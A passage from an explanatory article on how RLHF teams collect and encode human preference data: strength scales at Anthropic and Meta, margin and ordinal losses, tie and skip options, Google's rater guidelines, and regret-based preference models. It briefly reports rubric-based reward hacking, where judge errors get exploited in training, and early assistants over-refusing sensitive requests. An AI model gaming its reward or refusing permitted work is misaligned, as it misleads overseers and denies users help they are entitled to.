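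The reward model for completeness correctly predicted workers' comparisons 70.9% of the time, while the one for overall preference did so 57.2% of the time, not far above guessing. This suggests that the narrower question was easier to learn. Workers took about six minutes per question whether they marked errors in one answer or compared four.

The effect on the finished model was less clear. Raters preferred it to the preference-trained model on 30.5% of the 200 test questions, preferred the preference-trained model on 24.5%, and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce that gap of 61 wins to 49. The advantage in completeness, 39 wins to 19, is more convincing. Wu and colleagues used T5, a small model by current standards.

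*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) later found a larger gain. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in two answers, ticked reasons for each highlight and then chose the better answer. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version became the "rejected" answer in a pair with the next, so a single annotated answer produced 4.7 pairs on average.

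Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on the annotators' choices between answers. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated model would win about 73% of head-to-head comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. Having more training pairs doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because a version trained on no more pairs than the other methods still reached 1620. CH-Wang and colleagues tested only an 8-billion-parameter model and don't know whether the method would improve the strongest models.

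In this method, training discarded the overall choice. The team wonders whether it was needed at all, or whether it was useful because it forced annotators to read carefully. OpenAI gives the same defence of its claim annotations, but the overall choice was the only field it kept.

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a simple choice. Annotators highlighted about ten passages and ticked about forty reasons but took only 36 seconds longer, so they must have done much of that work during the time they would have spent reading and deliberating anyway. At the same share of the total time, WebGPT's extra fields would account for fewer than 300 of its 3,600 hours. The fields may well have taken longer, since contractors had to assess every claim, not only those they liked or disliked.

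Annotators showed moderate agreement on the overall choice but negligible agreement on the exact passages. CH-Wang's team doesn't see this as a fault, because nobody had asked annotators to mark everything. A pipeline that treated unmarked sentences as approved would therefore be inferring a judgment the annotators hadn't made.

### Training on written criteria

By 2026, many systems collected the criteria directly. In rubric-based training, an expert writes a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, and a language model judges whether each new answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combining these yes-or-no verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1, which rises when an answer meets the desirable criteria and avoids the undesirable ones.

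For the rice question, a rubric might give five points for stating a safe storage time, five for avoiding dangerous advice and one for a friendly tone. The curt answer A earns 10 of 11 points, or 0.91, and the friendly answer B earns 0.09, so the reward now reflects the rater's priorities.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system trained on expert-written criteria. Its improvements carried over to agent benchmarks it had not trained on, with models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The weak point is that the model applying the rubric can credit an answer with something it lacks, and training will then favour answers that cause this mistake.

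The Chinese platform RedNote uses detailed human ratings to keep its automated judges accurate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface where experts score search answers on separate criteria and rank them overall. Only one of two groups of experts sees the automated judge's reasoning, so it can't sway everyone. Senior experts settle the cases where the groups differ. The team uses the results to calibrate the judges, then uses the judges' scores to train the search model.

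WebGPT's instructions told contractors in words to put unsupported information first. RedNote builds a similar priority into its reward:

reward = B × U

U is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as conciseness and variety. B is a geometric mean, with a small constant added, of the scores for essentials such as factual grounding. If three essential scores are 1, 1 and 0, B is about 0.21, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.67. A concise and varied answer therefore still loses most of its reward if it is badly grounded.

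RedNote's scoring system matched experts' overall preferences with an AUC of 86.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A model trained to write out its reasoning before scoring reached 70.9, and a system that generated its own rubrics reached 72.1. In a live test, the share of answers that users properly read rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. The comparison model in that test had no reinforcement learning, so the live gains reflect the whole training method, not just the separate criteria.

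## Preference-strength scales at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI merged "much better" with "better" when it trained WebGPT. Anthropic and Meta also asked raters how strongly they preferred one answer to another. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these ratings for a single model. The two companies' papers describe three ways of converting the ratings.

### Anthropic's eight-point scale

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early chat assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, which continued the conversation. They marked their choice on a scale that, according to Lambert, had eight points, four for each reply, so there was no option for a tie.

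Lambert writes that Anthropic reduced these ratings to a binary signal for the reward model. According to the paper, Anthropic first dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed the weakest available preference, then treated the rest as binary "and of equal weight". On an eight-point scale, positions 4 and 5 produced no label, positions 1 to 3 all meant "A chosen", and positions 6 to 8 all meant "B chosen". The hesitant rater of the rice question who clicked position 4 would have had no effect on training, and a rater who clicked position 3 would have counted as much as one who clicked position 1.

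Anthropic's instructions partly prepared workers for this. They told workers to choose a button towards the middle if two replies were equally good or bad, and especially if both had serious problems, because this would help Anthropic "avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior". Only the two innermost buttons had that effect. If a worker interpreted "towards the middle" loosely and clicked one step further out, the click counted as a full preference for a bad reply.

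Later in the project, some workers could also edit a reply. Anthropic then stored the edited version as better than the original and left out the worker's comparison of the two original replies. This affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

The reward model still learned from binary labels how consistently workers preferred one reply to another. Bai and colleagues tested whether the gap between its scores for two replies matched workers' choices on comparisons it had not seen. When they trained it only on helpfulness data, the gap closely predicted how often workers chose the higher-scored reply, but not how much the choice mattered to them.

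### Choosing the more harmful reply

For a second dataset, Anthropic asked workers to try to make the model use toxic language or help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. The interface was nearly the same, but at each turn workers picked the more harmful reply.

Workers picked the more harmful reply, which Bai and colleagues call the worse one. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model to score the better reply in each pair higher, so the reply a worker picked must have entered training as the rejected one. This reversal did not distort what workers meant, since someone who finds one reply more harmful thinks the other is better in that respect.

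The problem was that the same click also decided how the conversation continued. Suppose a worker asks for help with robbing a bank, and the model refuses in one reply but offers vague tips in the other. If the worker picks the tips, the next turn continues from that reply. After a few turns, both replies may be bad. Comparing them then teaches the reward model that a vague robbery plan is better than a detailed one, but gives it no example of a good way out of the conversation.

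Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Their data never showed what such a reply might look like after the first turn. A flat refusal was probably enough for a high harmlessness score. Many early versions of the assistant overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

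Anthropic had chosen the inverted question because it suited its other research on how models can be made to cause harm. The team came to believe that the question had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to let workers mostly choose replies that improve the conversation. It's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the question itself, because using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem, so the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness data also mattered.

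When Anthropic asked workers to choose the less harmful reply in early versions of the experiment, some found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while rewarding its absence, which often led to errors in the data. The team planned to write clearer instructions. Another solution would be to ask workers separately which reply is better and which to continue from.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chat model of that name, reports that workers on its safety task compared two replies and also recorded whether each was safe. In 35% of these comparisons both replies were unsafe, which a preference alone would not have revealed. Adding a loss term that taught the reward model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones raised the share of unsafe replies it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. An auxiliary loss had brought no clear gain in WebGPT, but Meta measured its gain on safety, the same property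 its extra label recorded.

Meta also left out any comparison in which the worker preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer reply.

### Llama 2: strength as a margin

Meta's workers wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The standard loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), does not include that rating.

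If the reward model scores the chosen reply 0.5 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.474 and its slope with respect to the score gap is −0.38. Both are the same whether the worker rated the chosen reply slightly better or far better, so training pushes the scores apart equally in either case.

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin, m, that depended on the rating:

L = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

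With m = 1, the same gap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.974 and a slope of −0.62. The reward model now needs a gap of 1.5 to bring the loss down to 0.474. Meta tested a set of small margins and a set of large ones. For a score gap of 0.5, they work out as follows:

| Rating | Small margin | Loss | Slope | Large margin | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.974 | −0.62 | 3 | 2.579 | −0.92 |
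| Better | 2/3 | 0.780 | −0.54 | 2 | 1.701 | −0.82 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.613 | −0.46 | 1 | 0.974 | −0.62 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.474 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.474 | −0.38 |

Meta then measured how often each version of its helpfulness reward model agreed with workers on comparisons kept out of training:

| Rating in the test data | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
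| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins improved accuracy most where workers had a strong preference, which Meta considered the most important case, but average accuracy rose by only half a point. Meta tested on 14,000 comparisons, 1,000 held out from each of 14 weekly batches, and an accuracy of about 63% on a test of that size has a typical random error of 0.4 points. The differences between the three versions are somewhat more reliable than this error suggests, because all three were tested on the same comparisons, but the gain was small at best.

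As a side effect, the margins pushed the reward model towards extreme scores, and larger margins pushed it further. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores.

Suppose workers compare many similar pairs of replies, choose A over B three times in four, and give the same strength rating whichever reply they choose. Without a margin, the reward model's average loss is lowest when it scores A 1.10 above B, which correctly predicts that A wins 75% of the time. With a margin of 1, the best gap is 1.78, which would predict 86%. With a margin of 3, it is 3.70, which would predict 98%. The workers' choices are the same in all three cases, but with a margin the model's scores overstate how often people prefer A.

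### Llama 3: strength as a filter

A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but reports no figures. This is plausible because a reward model with more data can learn from people's choices which differences they agree on. The margin had also produced only a small gain in the Llama 2 test, so Meta had little to lose by dropping it.

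Workers still rated their preferences at four levels, now called "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". Meta used only comparisons with one of the top two ratings, both to train the reward model and for direct preference optimisation, which trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. The paper says this filtering follows Llama 2, but the Llama 2 paper describes a loss that gives the weakest rating a margin of zero instead of excluding it.

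With four levels of strength on each side, the three pipelines can be compared directly:

| Strength of preference | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Full vote | Vote with the largest margin | Full vote |
| Second | Full vote | Vote with a medium margin | Full vote |
| Third | Full vote | Vote with the smallest margin | No vote |
| Weakest | No vote | Vote with no margin | No vote |

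A worker who found a small flaw and answered "slightly better" would have influenced the first two systems but not the third. The worker could not have known this from the wording of the rating.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the weakest ratings. The Llama 2 reward models predicted them only about 54% to 55% of the time, and workers also agreed with each other less when replies were similar. Dropping "slightly better" is harder to justify, because the models reached about 60% there and so had learned something from those ratings. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose dramatically as the models improved, because workers increasingly had to choose between two good replies. If that continued with Llama 3, the filter removed a growing share of the workers' ratings.

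Llama 3's workers could also edit the reply they had chosen. Meta kept their original comparison and placed the edited reply above the other two, giving a ranking of three replies. Anthropic's earlier procedure kept only the edited reply and its original version.

### Raters who use the scale differently

A strength rating reflects the rater's habits as well as the replies. One person may call any clear preference "significantly better", while another saves that rating for dangerous mistakes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which presents a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, reports that agreement on ratings of both direction and strength was moderate, with a score of 0.489.

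A margin can turn such habits into differences in reward. Suppose one group of raters judges cooking answers and calls every preference "significantly better", and another judges travel answers and calls every preference "slightly better". Both groups choose the more popular answer three times in four. With Llama 2's large margins, the score gap that minimizes the loss would be 3.70 for cooking and 1.78 for travel. During reinforcement learning, improving a cooking answer would raise the reward about twice as much as improving a travel answer, although the two groups differ only in how they use the scale. With binary labels, both gaps would be 1.10.

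This is the best argument for discarding strength, but discarding it also has a drawback. Suppose three raters in four slightly prefer the friendly rice answer, B, while the fourth notices the dangerous storage time and calls A far better. A binary reward model scores B higher by 1.10. The fourth rater is outvoted and has no way to show that more is at stake.

An alternative to subtracting a margin is to multiply the loss by the strength of the preference. If "far better" counts as three votes and "slightly better" as one, the two sides of the rice question balance and the best score gap is zero. In the cooking and travel example, both gaps stay at 1.10, because a group that exaggerates does so for both answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested this scaled loss, which scored 92.7 on RewardBench, higher than both the ordinary loss and the margin version. Scaling removes only part of the problem,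 because a rater who exaggerates still has more influence than a cautious colleague on the same question.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) avoids choosing the size of the effect in advance. It treats the ratings as ordered categories and uses ordinal regression, in which thresholds divide the possible score gaps into ranges, one for each rating. A rating of "slightly better" is then evidence that the gap is small. If the reward model has scored two replies 4 points apart and that rating usually goes with a gap of about 1, training brings the scores closer together. The ordinary loss and the margin loss would keep pushing them apart.

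### ResponseRank and the MultiPref data

Comparing only ratings from the same person should also reduce the effect of rating habits. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *ResponseRank*. They argue that preference strength matters most when a system must choose between a safe option and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, because knowing which outcomes people prefer is then not enough.

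Their method sorts a rater's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger score gaps. It uses only the order. For one clear and one slight preference, with score gaps c and s, it maximises:

e^c / (e^c + e^s + 1) × e^s / (e^s + 1)

The first fraction is the probability that the clear preference ranks first, and the second is the probability that the slight one ranks above a fixed gap of zero. If both gaps are 0.5, the ordinary loss pushes each up with a force of 0.38, while ResponseRank pushes the clear one up with a force of 0.62 and leaves the slight one almost unchanged. If a rater calls every preference clear, there is no order to learn from, so the method uses the ordinary loss for that rater's comparisons.

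Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,500 comparisons between chatbot answers. Four of the 227 raters judged each comparison and marked their preference as clear or slight. The team trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per comparison and repeated the experiment 30 times. They ordered the comparisons by stated strength, by response time (on the theory that people decide faster when they feel strongly), by agreement among the four raters, or at random.

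Ordering by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary loss. Ordering by stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Stated strength did better than the random order and than response time, which performed poorly.

The test of stated strength was limited. Raters marked more preferences as slight than as clear, so a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different rating, and the method treated these as ordinary comparisons. Response time may have failed because the form also asked raters to judge separate qualities and justify their preferences, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Adding questions to a form can therefore spoil a signal that a simpler form would have provided.

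The gain from agreement needs a different caution, because the measure uses all four judgments of each comparison, while the ordinary loss used only one. The measure subtracts votes against the chosen answer from votes for it, counting a slight preference as half a vote, and divides by four. Three clear votes for an answer and one slight vote against it give (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625, while four slight votes for it give 0.5. The score can be negative if the other raters outvoted the one whose judgment was used in training, and the method then ranks that comparison near the bottom. Much of the benefit may come from spotting such doubtful labels. The method matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four judgments instead of one, so it used 2.8 times as many judgments in total.

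The experiment suggests that one person's rating is a weak signal. It doesn't show that strength ratings are worthless, because the agreement measure includes stated strength. A team with money for more judgments may gain more by asking other people the same question. Nvidia also relied on several raters per comparison, and excluded comparisons whose ratings averaged close to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1.

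Nvidia's raters also explained their preferences in writing, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes as a first for a public dataset of general chat preferences. Nvidia trained some reward models that could use these explanations, but its best one combined the Bradley-Terry approach with a model that predicts numerical ratings. It scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest result as of October 1, 2024. A successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), extends the human-annotated data to more tasks and languages.

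### What developers disclosed by 2026

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical preference record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. A team that stores its data in this format loses the record of how strong each preference was before choosing a loss function.

In the November 2026 edition of the RLHF textbook, Lambert writes that using strength ratings has improved training in some projects but has not become standard. The book's discussion of margins still names only two models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

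More recent practice is hard to check. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. It is also unknown how the newest models balance human and AI judgments. Raters for these models cannot learn from public sources whether clicking "significantly better" counts for more than clicking "slightly better".

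## Skip, tie and "can't tell" options, and Google's raters

A strength scale helps only if raters can tell which answer is better. When they can't, the honest reply is "I don't know", and developers have to decide whether to allow that reply and how to label it. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had removed one way for its raters to give that reply.

### The instruction to Gemini's raters

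Contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic rate answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new guidelines from TechCrunch's report. The old guidelines had contractors skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the area. They could still skip a prompt if it was missing much of the information or had harmful content that required a special consent form. Android Authority quotes the same wording, also from TechCrunch.

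One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to make the ratings more accurate, because a better-qualified person could then take over the task. It isn't publicly known whether Google passed skipped prompts to such people.

Google told Engadget that raters also judge style and format, and that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy because they would rate only what they understood. This is partly reasonable, since someone who knows no medicine can still see that an answer ignores half the question. But it works only if the form has separate fields for accuracy and presentation. If the form has a single overall score, a rating from someone who understood only the layout will look like a judgment of the whole answer.

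Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. If so, they are evaluation data, not training labels. Evaluation can still shape a model indirectly, which Google's statement doesn't rule out. If a team chooses between two versions by their average rating, the raters' guesses influence the choice.

Non-experts were rating answers on specialist topics before the rule changed. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, that in some cases told workers to rely on "current knowledge or quick web search". One training example was about Bard's dosage advice for a blood pressure drug.

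The Guardian interviewed Google's raters in September 2025, and Tangermann summarises its report in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. Raters without special expertise were still checking answers on astrophysics and medicine, and one worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer under pressure to go faster. Google repeated that the ratings had no direct effect on its models. It is unclear whether the 2024 rule still applies. The raters may not know what happens to their notes. One told The Guardian, "We had no idea where it was going, how it was being used".

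### Four ways to record "I don't know"

Suppose 100 raters compare the two rice answers. Forty of them know about food safety, and 36 of these choose the safe answer, A, while 4 choose the friendlier B. The other 60 can't tell which is better. The design of the form determines what the reward model learns from them:

| Design | What the 60 contribute | Share of votes for A | Best score gap, A minus B |
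|---|---|---|---|
| Skip that drops the item | Nothing | 90% | 2.20 |
| Tie | 60 labels of 0.5 | 66% | 0.66 |
| Forced choice, random guesses | 30 votes for each answer | 66% | 0.66 |
| Forced choice, 40 guess B | 20 votes for A, 40 for B | 56% | 0.24 |
| Forced rating with a note that the code ignores | Same as a forced choice | 56–66% | 0.24–0.66 |

A dropped comparison adds no term to the loss, so the scores depend only on the raters who could judge. A tie labeled as 50%, as in WebGPT, pulls the two scores together until the model predicts an even split.

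A tie therefore trains the reward model to score the two answers as equally good. This is correct if the rater understood both answers and judged them equal. If the rater doesn't know how long rice keeps, the tie is reinterpreted input, because training treats the rater's ignorance as a judgment of equality.

Random guessing has the same average effect as a tie but adds noise. At P = 0.9, a guess for A has a slope of −0.1 and a guess for B has a slope of +0.9. Their average is +0.4, the same as the slope for a tie (0.9 − 0.5).

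But people who don't know the facts may go by length or friendliness instead of guessing at random, and if more than 46 of the 60 choose B, the reward model will score the dangerous answer higher. As with the layouts for labelling tweets, collecting more answers of the same kind won't remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also push raters persistently in one direction. They propose ways to test this but present no data.

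A forced rating with a note could be the most useful of the four designs, because it lets the team decide how to handle ratings that have notes. The code could drop them, give them less weight or send the items to a specialist. If the code ignores the notes, the team gets ordinary forced choices and the notes go unread.

### Equal clips and incomparable clips

One of the early papers on training from human comparisons gave raters separate options for "equal" and "can't tell". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and could choose either clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them.

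The database stored each judgment as a pair of weights, one for each clip, which replaced z and 1 − z in the usual cross-entropy loss. A clear choice gave the chosen clip a weight of 1 and the other 0, while "equally good" gave each clip 0.5. If the model gives one clip of an equal pair a 75% chance of winning, the loss is 0.84, compared with its minimum of 0.69 at 50%. The database excluded pairs that raters marked as incomparable.

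The distinction suited the task because the two clips generally began from different situations. If one showed a car taking a bend and the other a car restarting after a crash, a rater could reasonably decline to say which was better driving without meaning that they were equally good.

Christiano and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated rater that knew the game's true score and reported a tie when two clips had earned the same score. They note that such ties still provide significant information as long as they are not too common. Because the simulated rater always knew the scores, this supports using ties for real equality but is little evidence about using them for "I don't know".

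To allow for mistaken choices, the system assumed a 10% chance that any response was random. It replaced the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, so the prediction never went above 95%. Suppose the model is 99% sure that a rater will choose the first clip, and the rater chooses the second. Both losses would lower the score gap between the clips, but the gradient has a size of 0.99 under the ordinary loss and only 0.15 with this allowance, so one bad guess does less damage. But the allowance is the same for every comparison, so it can't be used to identify which responses were guesses. It also treats a guess as equally likely to favor either clip.

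### Ratings without a settled preference

A "can't tell" button helps only if people realise that they can't tell. Ghafouri and colleagues studied non-attitudes, the survey-research term for answers with no real opinion behind them. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers have found that responses change greatly when a form offers "I don't know".

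Their method tests whether a person's ratings stay the same when they should. They propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, and comparing ratings of related items. They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, and the second to PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

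In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same annotator had scored an identical reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view.

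The classification depends on the researchers' judgment. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, partly because they used the type of content to decide. They also selected only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are.

The PluriHarms results are more relevant to Google's instruction. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and the share of annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points varied by subject:

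| Subject of the two prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |

One annotator gave the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people may lack the expertise to judge technical prompts like these. Google's old rule allowed raters to avoid that situation. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three pairs and no one tested what the annotators knew. Ratings of the Goldman Sachs prompts also averaged about 6, so they had less room to vary.

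### What the 18.6% figure measures

Their most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts, uses a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

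A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators with ratios above it. Leaving out the inconsistent half would therefore make the verdicts stricter as well as less noisy.

To test the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or both counts together, 28 of about 150. If the total was about 150, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts.

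The ratio also rises when an annotator distinguishes between milder and more severe prompts within a theme. Someone who gives 90 to a request for graphic animal cruelty and 20 to a mild one gets a higher ratio than someone who gives both 90. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have drawn finer distinctions, which would also explain why they seemed more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

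### Why an employer might restrict skipping

WebGPT's contractors could at first end a comparison by flagging the question, for example if it made no sense. OpenAI removed the flags because contractors overused them. Nakano and colleagues give no figures, so it is unclear whether contractors were avoiding work or were stricter than OpenAI about which questions made sense. OpenAI paid by the hour, so flagging didn't earn contractors more, but it could spare them a tedious comparison.

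Removing the flags may also have changed some labels. A contractor who met a nonsensical question still had to give an overall rating, and "Equally good" was the obvious choice. If they chose it, an item that the flag would have excluded entered training as a tie. That does little harm if both answers are useless, but it would matter more if contractors had been using the flags for questions they couldn't judge.

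A stronger argument for the employer is that skipping removes hard items from the data. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives good answers. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are on everyday subjects and 80% of those are good, while 100 are on specialist subjects and half of those are good, so the true rate is 77%. If raters skip 80 of the specialist answers and judge the rest correctly, the measured rate is about 79%, and the company learns little about the chatbot's weakest area.

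Forcing people to rate those 80 answers doesn't necessarily correct the figure. If they can't see the errors and approve 90% of the answers, the measured rate rises to 80%, further from the truth than before. The ratings would also make the answers on specialist subjects look good, whereas skipping would have left a visible gap. The rule helps if raters judge only what they can see, such as formatting, and the company reports those scores separately.

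Working conditions can lead raters to use a skip button too often or too rarely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those given estimated completion times said the estimates were often too short for accurate work, which gives people a reason to skip difficult items. But only 30% of all respondents said they were paid while no tasks were available, so a worker who skips a task and has to wait for another could lose money. The survey didn't measure how often anyone skipped, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer it.

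Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often raters use it and not penalising them for doing so. If many raters choose it for the same item, there may be a problem with the item or the instructions. If one rater chooses it far more often than others rating similar items, a supervisor can look into it. These checks let the employer deal with overuse without making everyone guess.

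They also suggest showing each annotator 5–8% of items twice. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would catch a rater who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, but not one who knows nothing about food safety and confidently picks the friendlier rice answer both times.

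## Telling raters what the learner assumes

Even when a rater knows the subject and answers consistently, the learner can learn the wrong thing from the answers, because the training code has to assume what the rater was judging. Someone comparing two clips of a delivery van might pick the van that has earned more points so far or the one driving more sensibly, and the click looks the same either way. Developers can change the learner's assumption to fit how people judge, or teach raters to judge the way the learner assumes.

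### Partial return and regret

Systems that learn from pairs of clips usually assume that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Researchers call this total the partial return, because it covers only part of the task. It takes the place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(clip 1 preferred) = sigmoid(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that a clip's partial return, the sum of its rewards, leaves out where the clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because its car has lost nothing yet, while the second car has lost points for the scrape, but most people would probably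 prefer the second clip.

They proposed that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

V* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. The formula therefore compares the best final score available at the start with the best one still available after the clip. A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0, and the preference formula becomes:

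P(clip 1 preferred) = sigmoid(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

The two assumptions can lead to different rankings of the same clips, as a simple delivery game shows. A van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination, so the best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on the third. In clip B it drives three moves straight towards the destination and finds no coins.

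| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip (partial return) | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves left to the destination | 9 | 3 |
| Best further score | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Best final score | 39 | 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 39 = 5 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Partial return favours A by one point and predicts that 73% of people will choose it. Regret favours B by five points and predicts that fewer than 1% will choose A. If raters nearly always choose B, a learner that assumes partial return can fit those choices only by adjusting its reward estimates. The coin is the only difference between the two totals, so the learner would conclude that collecting a coin loses points.

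When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of each decision, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins. This assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where people have little expertise.

When people made comparisons in a grid game, regret predicted their choices better than partial return did. Learners that assumed regret also behaved more as people wanted.

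### What partial return cannot detect

Partial return has another weakness that better raters can't fix. Suppose the learner believes that every move earns 2 points more than it really does. In two clips of three moves each, both totals rise by 6 and their difference stays the same, so no comparison of such clips can reveal the error. The error matters because an ordinary move now seems to earn 1 point instead of losing 1, so driving around forever would seem best for the van.

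This error can show up only when raters compare clips of different lengths. If the van reaches the destination after one move in one clip and drives for three moves in the other, the mistaken belief adds 2 points to one total and 6 to the other. Regret doesn't depend on such pairs, because changing the reward for every move also changes which routes are best. Knox and colleagues proved that a learner given unlimited comparisons based on regret can recover rewards that lead to the same best behaviour as the true ones. They also proved that partial return doesn't guarantee this in several situations, including when games can vary in length.

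*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. A clip's regret is the sum of the regret at each step. In the delivery game without coins, a move towards the destination adds 0 and a move away from it adds 2, one point for the move and one for undoing it. The learner looks for a number for each move that explains people's choices, and 0 and −2 fit. These numbers are advantages, as in COACH, except that they are measured against the best possible driving instead of the learner's current behavior.

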